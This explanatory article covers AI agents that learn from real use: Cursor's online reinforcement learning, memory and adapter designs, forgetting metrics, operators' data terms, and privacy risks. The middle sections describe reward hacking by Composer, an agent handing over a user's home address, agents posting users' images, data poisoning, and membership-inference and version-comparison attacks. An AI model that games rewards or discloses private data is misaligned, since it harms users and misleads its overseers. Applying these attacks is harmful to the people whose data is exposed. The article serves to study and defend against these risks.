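# Privacy, data poisoning and rollback in AI agents that learn from deployment

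## How agents learn from use, and what benchmarks leave out

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as reading files and running commands, then checking the result and choosing the next step. Its behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In most products the weights stay fixed after release. Developers of some newer agents keep changing them through deployment learning, which means using data from an agent's real use to change its lasting state. The place that stores a lesson is its carrier. The carrier may be the weights or an adapter, a small set of added weights that engineers can train, swap or remove without changing the base model. It may also be text, such as the agent's standing prompt, a memory full of notes, or a skill (a reusable saved procedure).

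A company usually builds a model by gathering data, training on it, freezing the weights, testing the frozen model and releasing it. Feedback from users shapes the data for the next model but doesn't change the current one. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Lee Robinson of the coding company Cursor describes this process as serial, with one big training run at a time. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that named models are usually released every few months. That interval gives people time to choose and clean the data, and the model they test is the one they release.

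Deployment learning removes most of the gap. The agent acts, its users react, software turns the reactions into an update, and the updated agent acts again. At that pace, nobody reads more than a small fraction of the data. A less obvious difference is that the agent's own behaviour helps generate the data it learns from, as Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*. For example, a coding agent that stops proposing risky edits no longer gets feedback on them.

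### Three working loops

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI models. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build that November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026); Cursor's accounts of its training predate both events. The company first tried learning from live use on Tab, a model that predicts the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The training signal was whether the user accepted the suggestion. If the developers want Tab to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%, they can set a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25 on average, which is positive exactly when *p* is above 0.25. The production reward is more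 complicated but follows the same principle. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) described a larger version of the loop, which Cursor uses to train Composer, the model behind its coding agent. The editor first converts users' actions into signals. Data pipelines collect billions of tokens (words and pieces of words) from interactions with the current checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent's learned state, and turn them into rewards. Training then adjusts all of the model's weights. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites and deploys it if they show no significant regression. Each round takes about five hours.

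Developers release new versions quickly because the update rule gives an unbiased estimate only on data that the current model produced. After each update they need fresh reactions to the new version, and they can get them only by releasing it. The gains from one such effort were modest. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These are the company's own figures, and its post gives no error ranges.

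*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system built around an adapter. The name stands for continual learning as a service. Continual learning is the older field this work builds on, and it means learning from a sequence of data over time while keeping earlier abilities. A developer connects an existing agent to CLaaS by changing one line of code. The server answers the agent's requests and saves each attempt, with its reward, in a replay buffer, a store of past examples that training mixes into later updates. Once the buffer holds 32 examples, a parallel process starts updating the adapter on random batches from it, and the server loads each new version without stopping. The system drops attempts when the buffer passes 512 entries or when they are too old to fairly represent the current model's behaviour.

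The test measured how well a model keeps rules under pressure. Fallah and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a system prompt with several rules. A second model had up to three tries per scenario to make it break one, adjusting its approach after every failure. A short program checked each reply and set the reward. The stream held 100 scenarios in five groups of 20. Without learning, the model kept its rules 27.2% of the time. With earlier attacks and verdicts added to the prompt, a form of in-context learning, it finished at 24.1%. The best weight-updating method finished at 75.2%, and its score on earlier groups fell by an average of 4.2 percentage points, compared with 8.9 for the in-context version. That final score covers scenarios the adapter had already trained on. The average on groups still to come is a fairer measure of generalisation, and it was 61.2% against 28.3%. The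 difference is large, but it comes from one task with one small model, and Fallah and colleagues call the work a prototype.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes PAHF, a system that learns by keeping short plain-language notes instead of updating the model's weights. It isolates each user's notes from everyone else's. Given an instruction, the agent searches the user's notes. If the instruction is ambiguous and no note settles it, the agent asks the user before acting. If the user corrects the result, a language model judges whether the correction contains something personal and worth keeping. If so, the model condenses it and either rewrites the closest existing note or adds a new one.

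A short proof supports letting an agent both ask questions before it acts and receive corrections afterward. Let *T* be the number of tasks, *K* the number of times the user's preferences switch during them, and γ the share of tasks that are ambiguous. If the agent asks up to *k* questions with *m* equally informative answers each, and updates its notes after the first error following a switch, the expected number of mistakes grows no faster than *K* + γ*T*·*m*^(−*k*). Each switch causes about one mistake, and asking two questions with four answers each reduces the chance of error on an ambiguous task to roughly one in sixteen. An agent that never receives corrections can't detect a switch, so its mistakes grow in proportion to *T*. The proof assumes that the corrections are true.

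The experiments, which used language models as simulated users, support this. In a household test with 40 such users, PAHF chose correctly 70.5% of the time after learning, against 32.3% for an agent without memory. Liang and colleagues then changed every user's preferences and let the agents learn again, and PAHF reached 68.8%. An agent that could ask questions but took no corrections fell from 54.1% to 35.7%, below the 44.8% of the agent without memory, because it relied on its outdated notes instead of asking. The same ask-only agent did better in an online-shopping test (56.0%, against 70.3% for PAHF), so the harm from outdated notes depends on the task. None of the simulated users had any reason to mislead the agent.

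Stored notes do not always help, either. On *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), a set of tasks that build on one another, systems with dedicated memory management did worse than systems that simply left earlier work in the model's context.

Suppose a coding assistant combines these designs and has 10,000 users. They share one adapter, which the operator updates from everyone's sessions every five hours, making 1,752 releases a year. Each user also has a separate memory for personal preferences and project notes. A lesson in the adapter reaches every user, whereas storing it in one user's memory confines any harm or benefit to that user.

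### Forgetting, and how researchers measure it

The classic worry about an assistant that learns from use is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data. Training changes the weights to reduce errors on the new data. Older abilities depend on the same weights, and nothing in the basic procedure protects those abilities.

In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) made 20 tasks from images of handwritten digits, rotating the images by a different angle for each task. An ordinary network trained on the data in shuffled order reached an average accuracy of 0.83. The same kind of network reached 0.53 when trained on the tasks one after another, and 0.43 when it made five passes over each task instead of one.

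Freezing the weights would prevent forgetting and learning alike. Researchers speak of a tension between stability, the ability to keep old skills, and plasticity, the ability to acquire new ones. To measure where a learner ends up, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato test it on every task after each stage of training. Write *R*(*i*, *j*) for the accuracy on task *j* after the learner has finished task *i*, with *T* tasks in all. Then:

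- Average accuracy = [*R*(*T*, 1) + … + *R*(*T*, *T*)] / *T*, the mean over all tasks at the end.
- Backward transfer = the mean, over all tasks except the last, of *R*(*T*, *i*) − *R*(*i*, *i*). It compares the final accuracy on a task with the accuracy just after learning it.

Negative backward transfer means forgetting, and positive backward transfer means that later learning helped with earlier tasks. Suppose the coding assistant learns Python repairs, then database queries, then a new web framework, with these made-up accuracies:

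| After training on | Python | Databases | Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Databases | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Framework | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Average accuracy is (0.70 + 0.80 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.80. Accuracy on Python fell by 0.20 after the assistant learned it, and accuracy on databases fell by 0.05, so backward transfer is (−0.20 − 0.05) / 2 = −0.125.

*Gradient Episodic Memory with a Soft Constraint for Continual Learning* (2020) treats average accuracy as an indicator of the balance between stability and plasticity, but it is a poor indicator on its own. Suppose two assistants both finish with an average of 0.80. The first scores 0.90 in a new framework but has become less accurate on earlier tasks. The second scores 0.80 on every task, just as it did when it learned each one, so its backward transfer is zero. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato would prefer the second,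 because they rank learners of similar accuracy by transfer. A team that works all day in the new framework might reasonably prefer the first.

Both numbers also depend on how the tasks are divided. If Python and databases are merged into a single task, with test sets of equal size, the merged task scores 0.825 when its training ends and 0.75 at the finish. Backward transfer is then −0.075 and average accuracy is 0.825, although the assistant is the same. Korte and colleagues argue that this makes many published comparisons hard to interpret, and they found a stronger effect in small controlled experiments. They trained one network to imitate another whose weights drifted along a fixed path, and they divided that path into 5, 10 or 50 tasks while keeping the computing budget the same. Because the training schedule followed these divisions, changing them changed the network's errors as well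 as its score.

### What a standard benchmark takes for granted

The measures above come from continual-learning research, where a standard benchmark splits a fixed dataset into tasks and presents them in order. This design rests on six assumptions, most of them unstated.

| Assumption | In the benchmark | In the coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted data | Researchers chose the examples and know the right answers | Software guesses the right answer from what users keep, undo or complain about |
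| Known task boundaries | The researchers, and often the learner, know where one task stops | Thousands of projects arrive mixed together and change without notice |
| Free storage of old examples | The learner may keep past examples, up to some number | Past examples are customers' code |
| No deletion requests | An example has no owner who could want it back | A user closes an account and wants the data gone |
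| No attacker | Nobody gains from a wrong answer | Anyone with an account can send training data |
| No effects outside the test | A mistake lowers a score | A mistake breaks a build or wipes a directory |

Storage is rarely unlimited, though. *Beyond Supervised Continual Learning* (2022), a review, notes that many methods restrict how many samples they keep. These limits account only for space, not for other drawbacks of keeping samples, and it is tempting to keep more because doing so can improve accuracy. In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's image tests, accuracy rose from 0.487 to 0.654 as the store of old examples grew from 200 to 5,120. For the assistant's operator, the same improvement would mean keeping more customers' files.

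The same review says that boundaries are usually known in the default set-up, and that an algorithm may rely on such assumptions even when its designers didn't intend it to. Some evidence supports this warning. In experiments for *LibContinual* (2025), a software library for testing these methods, some methods lost much of their performance when the researchers removed idealised conditions, such as being able to go over a task's data many times.

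Newer benchmarks are closer to real work but don't cover the whole list. For *Continual Learning Bench*, two or three domain experts reviewed each task for realism, knowledge that carries over between steps, and room to improve with experience. The review criteria did not include hostile input or deletion. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions, *Position* (2026) finds that current benchmarks mostly add changes to existing test environments. Researchers still choose those changes, such as switching games or altering the reward.

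The first weakness in Cursor's loop is how far its data can be trusted. The training signal comes only from what the user did after an edit, with no direct record of whether the edit was right. Cursor has already found two faults in its rewards that let Composer avoid penalties without writing better code, and neither involved an attacker.

The CLaaS test deliberately drops the assumption that there is no attacker, and the model faces one in all 100 scenarios. But the attacker can only send messages. A separate program, which the attacker can't reach, decides the reward. Products seldom have such a program. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), which discusses agents that improve from experience, observes that production feedback is often a single recorded run with incomplete information about what went wrong and no way to reproduce it. Without a separate program to decide the reward, the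 person who sends a hostile message may also rate the reply.

PAHF's weak point is the task boundary. Liang and colleagues knew when each simulated user's tastes changed because they made the change, but the agent had to infer it from complaints. The ask-only version could not do this, and its performance collapsed. A real user who switches to a new testing tool may fix the output by hand without telling the agent.

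Storage and deletion then fail in any of these designs as soon as a real customer leaves.

### Exposure, poisoning and reversal

**Exposure** occurs when private information from one person's use of the agent reaches someone who should not have it. For example, a user of the coding assistant opens a file that contains a database password, the session goes into the next training batch, and the resulting adapter serves 9,999 other people. Information can leak without being repeated word for word. Membership inference tests whether a given record or person was in the training data, and a positive result can be damaging enough if the data came from engineers at a company that has not announced its product. An observer can study 1,752 versions of the assistant a year, each separated from the next by five hours of users' work, compared with only one version of a model that is released once. The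 separate memories keep each user's notes away from other users, but they store private material as readable text.

**Data poisoning** is supplying data intended to make a learning system behave as the supplier wants. An attacker has to get at a frozen model's training set before release, but anyone with an ordinary account can take part in the assistant's training, and never has to wait more than five hours for the next chance. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the learning agent as both the target of an attack and the means by which it spreads, because a false lesson from one session shapes later behaviour, which shapes the data for later updates. Honest users can do similar damage by approving code that looks fine but is wrong. Average accuracy and backward transfer would not reveal any of this damage unless the test happened to include the affected behaviour.

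**Reversal** means undoing something the agent has learned. Rollback does this by returning the agent's learned state to an earlier version. If the operator discovers a bad adapter a week after its release, 33 more updates have already been built on it, and rolling back discards what everyone taught the assistant in the meantime. Rollback also leaves the separate memories unchanged, including any notes that the bad adapter influenced. Deleting one person's data is harder, because erasing the original sessions leaves derived records in place. These are the summaries, embeddings (numerical codes for text), skills and other items that the system made from the sessions. Removing the influence of chosen data from a trained model is called unlearning. Backward transfer, the field's favourite measure, counts successful unlearning as forgetting, for example when the assistant correctly loses an ability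 that it had only from a departed user's code.

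## Choosing what to learn from and where to store it

Before an agent learns anything, its operator chooses which data it may learn from and which carrier will hold each lesson. These two choices largely determine how hard it will be to contain or undo a bad lesson. An operator can train a stored note into an adapter at any time, but nobody can reliably turn one lesson in an adapter back into a note. That is a good reason to start with the carrier that is easiest to undo.

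Researchers usually sort learning agents by whether their weights change. The agents in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) keep their weights frozen and store what they learn in the harness, the software around the model that holds its prompts, memories and skills. *ENGRAM* (2026) sorts published methods in much the same way, but according to a footnote, it does not count training a separate memory controller or skill router as updating the model. So a company could truthfully say that its language model is frozen while training a smaller network on users' sessions, and that network could also pick up private details or false lessons.

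### Six carriers compared

Learning in weights can mean changing the whole model, training one adapter for everyone, or training one for each user. The usual kind of adapter, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so the model computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* is 4,096 × 4,096 and the thin matrices have a shorter side of 16, the adapter stores 131,072 numbers for it, compared with about 16.8 million in *W*. Since the adapter is less than 1% of the size of *W*, a separate one for each of 10,000 users is at least conceivable.

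The table assumes that all users share the same prompt and skills, while each has a separate memory.

| Carrier | Who a bad lesson affects | Who could extract a private one | Can a person inspect it? | Removable alone? | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | Everyone | Any user, by questioning the model | No | No, short of retraining or unlearning | Older abilities may fade, and updates are expensive |
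| Shared adapter | Everyone | Any user, by questioning the model | No | Only the whole adapter, with everyone's lessons | Tends to follow the majority where users disagree |
| Per-user adapter | One user | Someone with access to that user's account | No | Only the whole adapter, with that user's lessons | One person supplies little data |
| Shared prompt | Everyone | Any user who gets the model to repeat it | Yes | Yes, by editing the text | Takes up context on every request |
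| Per-user memory | One user | Someone who gets the agent to reveal that user's notes | Yes, if the product shows it | The note, but not what the system made from it | Search may miss a note or return an outdated one |
| Shared skill | Users whose tasks call for it | Anyone who can read or run it | Yes | The skill, but not what the system made from it | Helps only with tasks that fit it |

The operator's own staff may be able to read any of the text carriers. Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026) reviewed 180 sources in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* and found direct evidence of privacy protection only in controlled tests of memory. For the other carriers, they had to rely on results from other settings.

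### One correction, six places to put it

Suppose an engineer asks the coding assistant to rename a database column, and it deletes the old column before copying its contents. She tells it to copy the data first, and adds that in this project only people may run database changes, because the tables for Orbit, an unannounced product, have no backups until the launch in March. Her message contains a lesson that would help almost anyone, a project rule that would annoy many other teams, and a trade secret.

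If the operator trains the shared adapter or the full weights on the whole message, all three go into the next release. Other users may get safer column changes, but the assistant may also become reluctant to run database changes they want. The name Orbit will also have influenced weights that serve strangers. Extraction experiments can test whether anyone could recover the name after a single appearance. The engineer may notice no improvement, since her message is one of thousands in the batch.

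A per-user adapter would keep Orbit from reaching the other 9,999 users, but a single correction is very little to train on. A line in the shared prompt would work immediately, but the prompt would grow with every contributor. If each of the 10,000 users added one 20-token line, the model would have to process 200,000 tokens of these lines on every request.

Her own memory is the natural place for the house rule and the facts about Orbit. A note there can take effect in her next session, but the one saying that the tables have no backups will be wrong after March. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) warns that an old summary can override fresh evidence because the search ranks it higher. An expiry date on the note would help.

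The general lesson, to copy the column, compare the two versions and then delete the old one, can be stored as a shared skill without mentioning Orbit. The skill needs more checking than a note because the assistant may carry it out as well as read it. Ding and colleagues describe how an agent can take a skill distilled from one successful attempt and replay it in a situation where it no longer fits.

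So a sensible default is to split the message, keep the private and local parts in her memory, and share only the rewritten general part. With 10,000 users, a language model will usually do the splitting. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) treats extracting lessons as one of the agent's own actions, whose quality determines the data for later training. If the model misclassifies the house rule as general advice, it will share the rule with all users.

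### Shared or per-user learning

The argument for sharing is that a mistake that is rare for each user gives the operator many examples when data from enough users is pooled. If a certain mistake happens to each user about once in 200 days, the assistant makes it about 50 times a day across all 10,000 users, or roughly ten times per five-hour update. A memory kept for a single user would get its second example only after about 200 days. Without sharing, every user also has to teach the assistant the same things.

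Pooling works badly when users want different things. Suppose 6,000 users prefer short functions and 4,000 prefer long ones, and their requests don't show which they prefer. An adapter trained to maximize approval will write short functions, and its average score will look good even though it disappoints 4,000 people. Such preferences belong in per-user carriers even when they contain nothing private.

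A per-user store isolates its contents only as long as they stay there. Lin and colleagues give the example of an agent that keeps conversations on the user's device but sends summaries of them to a shared skill library. Fewer raw conversations reach the company's servers, but this does not limit what the shared skills reveal. The coding assistant would have the same problem if its operator used per-user memories to choose examples for the shared adapter.

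### The case for weights and the case for memory

An agent with external memory can look up notes on what happened before, but reading them doesn't make its model more skilled. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* makes this objection and proposes TMEM, which lets an agent write experience into a small LoRA adapter while it works. The adapter then influences later decisions, so the software doesn't have to put the same evidence back into the prompt. Notes also become harder to use as they accumulate. According to the *Position* paper on agentic evolution, systems that simply append and retrieve records often fill up the context and return irrelevant material.

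*Parametric Skills* (2026) addresses a related problem. A model has to find the right written instructions and then follow all their details. The paper uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network, to turn a written skill into an adapter. The system revises the skill as text, converts it, tests the result on tasks and accepts only versions that pass. Each adapter therefore has a readable source. The paper also explores merging accepted skills into one global adapter, after which an operator can no longer remove a skill just by unloading its file.

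The main argument for external memory is control. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a user's birthday. Nobody can point to where it is stored in the weights, so it is hard to check or delete, and adding each new fact takes more training. The survey says that, for these reasons, most deployed agents favour stores that people can inspect. *Skill-Pro* (2026) accepts that weight updates perform strongly but objects to the computation they require and the risks of forgetting and overspecialisation. It improves written skills instead, checking revisions before accepting them and using scores to maintain the collection.

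Sorting the lessons by kind resolves much of this disagreement. The lesson to copy data before deleting a column is useful across thousands of projects and reveals nothing about anyone, so it is worth training into the weights even though that makes it harder to remove. The date of Orbit's launch is private, concerns one team and will soon be out of date, so putting it in the weights would gain almost nothing.

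Memory does not automatically give the user control, either. Only people with access to a database can read the text in it, and the person the text describes may not be one of them. OpenAI's recent memory system builds a picture of the user from past conversations and updates it automatically (Tom's Guide, *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*). Users can read a summary, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says it may leave out details the system can still use.

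### Does deleting a memory settle the matter?

Deleting a memory removes the information if the system has never used the memory to make anything else and no source remains from which the system could recreate it. Real products often meet neither condition. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it. OpenAI tells users to delete both the saved memory and the original chat, and to remove the information from the memory summary, files and connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. If a user turns memory off and later turns it back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats that remain.

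Another option, labelled "Don't mention this again", reduces future references without deleting the source. Ding and colleagues similarly treat much of what is called forgetting in agents as a change to what the search returns rather than an erasure. A record can drop out of the search results but remain in a summary, so an agent's failure to answer a question about a deleted fact is weak evidence that the fact is gone. Lin and colleagues stress that other learned state may still contain a fact even after the component that reads memory has stopped using it.

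Suppose the engineer deletes her note about Orbit. The original session may still be in a log and in the replay buffer. The assistant may have written a project summary from the note and used the summary to revise a skill. If the session went into an adapter update last week, every release since then has built on that update. The assistant may also have put the name into a code comment that a colleague copied elsewhere. The requirements of erasure law depend on these derived records as well as on the note.

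Memory is still the easiest of the six carriers to clean up, provided the operator keeps it out of the training data and records what the system derives from each note. If the operator does neither, deleting a note removes little more than the copy the user can see.

### Permission to use, keep and train

A user who lets the assistant open a configuration file to fix a bug has permitted it to use that file in that session. Keeping a copy for later sessions and training on the file each need separate permission, because the risks are different.

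Even permission for immediate use can allow more than the user expects. KSL reported that Matt Robb asked Muse, Meta's always-on agent, to sell a keyboard. Muse agreed a sale and gave the buyer Robb's home address, and the buyer turned up at night. Robb had chosen "always allow" for a marketplace profile that included the address, but he thought the agent would check with him before sharing it.

Stored data can leak whether or not a model ever learns from it. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites, according to Scripps News' *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*. The agents could access the images because OpenAI held them as training data. The company says it strips names and metadata from such data, but it would not say whether the images showed real people.

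Training adds the risk that the data will affect what other people see, and deleting the stored copy does not undo that.

### What the large companies' terms allow

In autumn 2026 the main consumer products of all four companies below train on conversations by default:

- OpenAI uses conversations from Free, Plus and Pro accounts unless the user turns off "Improve the model for everyone", according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. It keeps saved chats until the user deletes them. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says that permanent deletion then follows within 30 days, except for chats that the company has already separated from the account or must keep for security or legal reasons.
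- Anthropic once trained on Claude conversations only if the user had agreed. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, recorded the change of default. In its notice to users, Anthropic said that it would keep data for five years if they allowed training, and that the new terms covered only new or resumed chats and coding sessions. Turning training off cuts the period for new chats to 30 days, Scripps News reports.
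- Google uses one setting for Gemini, Keep Activity, to control both saved history and training. With it off, Google still keeps each conversation for 72 hours, according to Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*. Chats that human reviewers have read stay for up to three years, even if the user deletes the history.
- Meta can use requests to Muse by default, with an option to turn this off, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports. Scripps News quotes Meta as saying that the choice also applies to previous interactions. That would stop further use of old conversations, which is different from removing their influence from a model that Meta has already trained.

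Terms can differ within one company. Engadget says that Meta gives users of Meta AI, the chatbot in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, no way to opt out in the United States. For voice conversations on its Quest headsets, Meta says it stores transcripts and recordings for up to a year to improve its products and stops using them for that once the user deletes them.

The companies also differ in how they link permission to store conversations with permission to train on them. OpenAI has separate controls for memory and training, so a user can let ChatGPT remember past conversations without offering them as training data. Google has a single switch for saved history and training, so Gemini users who want to avoid training must give up their saved history. Anthropic users who agree to training also agree to much longer storage.

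Opting out of training does not cover all of a user's data. If a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down in ChatGPT, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, finds similar exceptions at Anthropic for feedback and for material flagged in safety reviews, and Google's terms have one for feedback. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a separate setting for training on the user's wider coding environment, which the ChatGPT opt-out does not change. Google (2026) says that its activity settings do not control whether it uses chats to make anonymised data for improving its services.

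The feedback exception would matter a great deal for the coding assistant, because it learns from feedback. A user who clicks thumbs down on one bad suggestion may not realise that the same session includes a password file. The operator could train on the rated suggestion alone, or show the user what else the click would send.

An opt-out can also come too late. OpenAI's covers only new conversations. If the coding assistant is updated every five hours, a user who finds such a setting after 30 days has already been through 144 updates. The assistant would have to ask users before their first session for their choice to have much effect.

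### Agents that are always on

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes dots, agents introduced in September 2026 that each have their own computer and work across the apps a user connects. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* reports that a dot can read permitted sources and save private notes before anyone asks it to do anything. Disconnecting an app stops new access but does not erase what the dot has saved. Users cannot currently view or edit individual memories, and resetting the dot deletes its conversations, memories and scheduled tasks together. This memory is therefore about as hard for the user to inspect or correct as a per-user adapter, even if every note is plain text.

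Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push* reports that people on personal plans can stop OpenAI from training on their conversations and their dots' work, and that OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default. Muse gives each person a private virtual machine on Meta's infrastructure, and Axios reports that Meta is working on a confidential version whose contents Meta could not see.

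No setting accounts for the other people whose information is in the data. Veronica Rivera, a Georgia Tech researcher quoted by KSL, points out that an agent reading someone's inbox also reads what friends and family wrote, though they may never have agreed to it. The coding assistant will have the same problem with files written by colleagues, contractors and customers, because one engineer cannot reasonably give permission for all of them with a click.

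The operator can deal with part of this by labeling each session record with whether the system may keep it, until when, and whether training may use it. Any summary or skill made from several sessions would take the strictest terms among them, so one session barred from training would keep the whole summary or skill out of training. These restrictions would limit what the assistant learns. If 6,000 of the 10,000 users work under contracts that exclude training, the shared adapter will learn only from the other 4,000, minus those who opt out, and hobby projects may shape the assistant that companies use.

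## How learned state reveals private information

A learning agent can leak private data in four ways. The model can repeat text from its training data. An observer can work out that a particular record was used in training. Someone who queries the agent before and after an update can infer what data went into the update. And the agent can disclose its stored memories, or the summaries and skills it made from them. A model released once can leak data in the first two ways, while the coding assistant, with 1,752 releases a year and a memory for every user, can leak it in all four.

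### Repeating the training text

Training on a text raises the probability the model assigns to each next token in it. If a string appears many times or is very unusual, the model may learn it well enough to reproduce it, which researchers call memorisation. Anyone using the ordinary chat window can see this happen. To measure it, a tester gives the model the opening words of training passages and counts how often it completes them exactly.

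Checking whether a model completes a secret exactly misses secrets that it has only partly learned. Suppose a session contained a six-digit door code. The tester can measure how probable the model finds the sentence with the real code, then repeat the measurement with 9,999 random codes. If the model had learned nothing about the code, the real one would rank first in only about one in 10,000 such tests. Ranking first is strong evidence of memorisation, even if the model never prints the code. The operator can run this test at any time, but users can run it only if the product returns probabilities.

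The risk also depends on how the operator trains the model. Fine-tuning on whole sessions usually teaches the model to predict the user's words along with everything else. Reinforcement learning, which Cursor uses, mostly changes the probability of what the agent wrote, so a password in a user's file would get into the weights mainly when the agent copies it into a reply or a command. Coding agents often copy strings from files, so reinforcement learning reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

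### Testing whether training used a record

In membership inference, an observer who already has a record tries to tell whether the model was trained on it. The observer sees the probabilities the model gives to the text, or a score based on them, and the test measures how well the score separates records used in training from other records. A common score is perplexity, which is low when the model gives each next word a high probability. Low perplexity alone is weak evidence that a record was used in training, because a stock phrase scores low in any model. The observer also needs to know how the text would have scored if the model had not been trained on it.

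An earlier version of the same model can supply that comparison. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) uses the checkpoint from before fine-tuning, and compares the two models' probabilities at the places where the newer model's first guess for the next word is still wrong. Each test takes two passes through a model, compared with about 42 and 101 for two older methods, and the attacker doesn't have to train anything.

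Few outsiders hold both checkpoints. *JUMP* (2026), which tests language models that generate text in several places at once (diffusion models), gives two realistic cases where someone would: when an open model has a published derivative, and when a developer audits its own work. A service that keeps learning adds another case, in which users never receive the old weights but can save the old version's outputs.

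A membership test can mislead if the known members are old documents and the non-members are new ones, because it can score well just by telling old text from new. *CheckMIABench* (2026) avoids this by drawing both groups from one shuffled collection. For OLMo 7B, an open model, it tests the checkpoint at training step 400,000, with members from data used before that step and non-members from data used between steps 401,000 and 452,000. The coding assistant's sessions do not arrive in shuffled order, and next week's may concern different tools. A fair comparison group would be sessions that the operator had held back at random from the same five hours.

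### Comparing one version with the next

How an update changes a model depends on the data used for the update. Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) showed in *Updates-Leak* how much an observer could learn about that data from the change in small classifiers. They sent the same 100 inputs to a classifier before and after an update and subtracted one set of output probabilities from the other. To interpret the difference, they built a copy of the classifier, made 10,000 separate updates to it, and trained a second network to predict the data used in each update from the change in outputs.

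When an update consisted of a single image, this network identified the image's class with 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, compared with about 10% for guessing. When an update contained 100 images, it identified the most common class only 29% of the time, so combining images hid much of the information. Salem and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the image from a single-image update, and on CIFAR-10 their reconstructions were closer to the original than a random image of the same class. The attacker did not need a copy of the private record, because the attacker's 100 inputs had no special connection with the new data.

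*How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* (2022) again considered an observer who has a candidate record. It introduced the first black-box attacks that combine existing membership tests across an original model and its updated versions. Black-box attacks use only a model's outputs.

#### Why two versions reveal more than one

Michel, Basu and Kaufmann (2026), in *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks*, analyse the simplest thing that can learn from data, an average. Suppose a system receives numbers in batches of 100 and publishes the average of everything so far after each batch. After nine batches the average is 50.0, and after ten it is 50.2. Anyone can now work out the average of the tenth batch:

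10 × 50.2 − 9 × 50.0 = 52

One person's number makes up a thousandth of the overall average but a hundredth of the tenth batch's average. Its share of the overall average shrinks as more batches arrive, but the averages published just before and just after the tenth batch still reveal as much as before. Michel and colleagues prove that, for averages of normally distributed data, the releases just before and just after a record's batch contain all the evidence about that record.

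An update changes a neural network's weights by roughly the sum of many small contributions from individual records. Michel and colleagues used this to attack an image classifier trained with noise added to protect privacy. The attacker could read the weights of every release. Of the attacks they compared, only theirs could still demonstrate some leakage as the number of releases grew.

So a session's age protects it less than it seems to. Someone who saved the agent's versions from just before and just after the January update that included a session can still compare them in December and trace the session to a single batch, even though it is by then a small part of a year's training.

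#### Results on language models

*Timing is Everything* (Fu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack for inferring which versions of a model were trained on a given record. The attacker queries every version with the same text and records the series of scores. The attacker also builds a series of stand-in models, adding and removing known training records between versions, and uses them to train a small network to recognise when a record enters or leaves the training data.

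The largest tests targeted Llama 3, with 3 billion or 8 billion parameters, and used perplexity as the score. The researchers updated the model 40 times through an adapter, and each addition or removal affected 1% of a set of questions and answers. When the attack marked a version as including a record, it was right 96% to 99% of the time. It found 75% to 92% of the versions that included the record. The F1 score, which combines these two rates, ranged from 84 to 95 out of 100. Judging each version separately gave F1 scores of 66 to 74, and comparing only neighbouring versions gave 38 to 52.

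The poor result for neighbouring versions differs from Michel and colleagues' result because the two attackers know different things. The attacker in *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* knows which update may have included the record and only has to decide whether it did, while the attacker in *Timing is Everything* has to find the right update among dozens. That is hard because a record's score can jump as much after an update that didn't include it as after one that did. A colleague who remembers which afternoon an engineer reported a bug can therefore test for that report much more easily than a stranger, and may need only two saved versions.

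The attack depends on seeing nearly every version, so these scores don't measure the risk to the coding assistant. On Pythia-70M, a much smaller language model, F1 fell from 90 to 73 when the attacker saw half of the versions, and to 48 with a quarter. A crude attack that marked nearly every version as containing the record scored 78 on that model with full access, which is higher than the main attack scored with a quarter of the versions.

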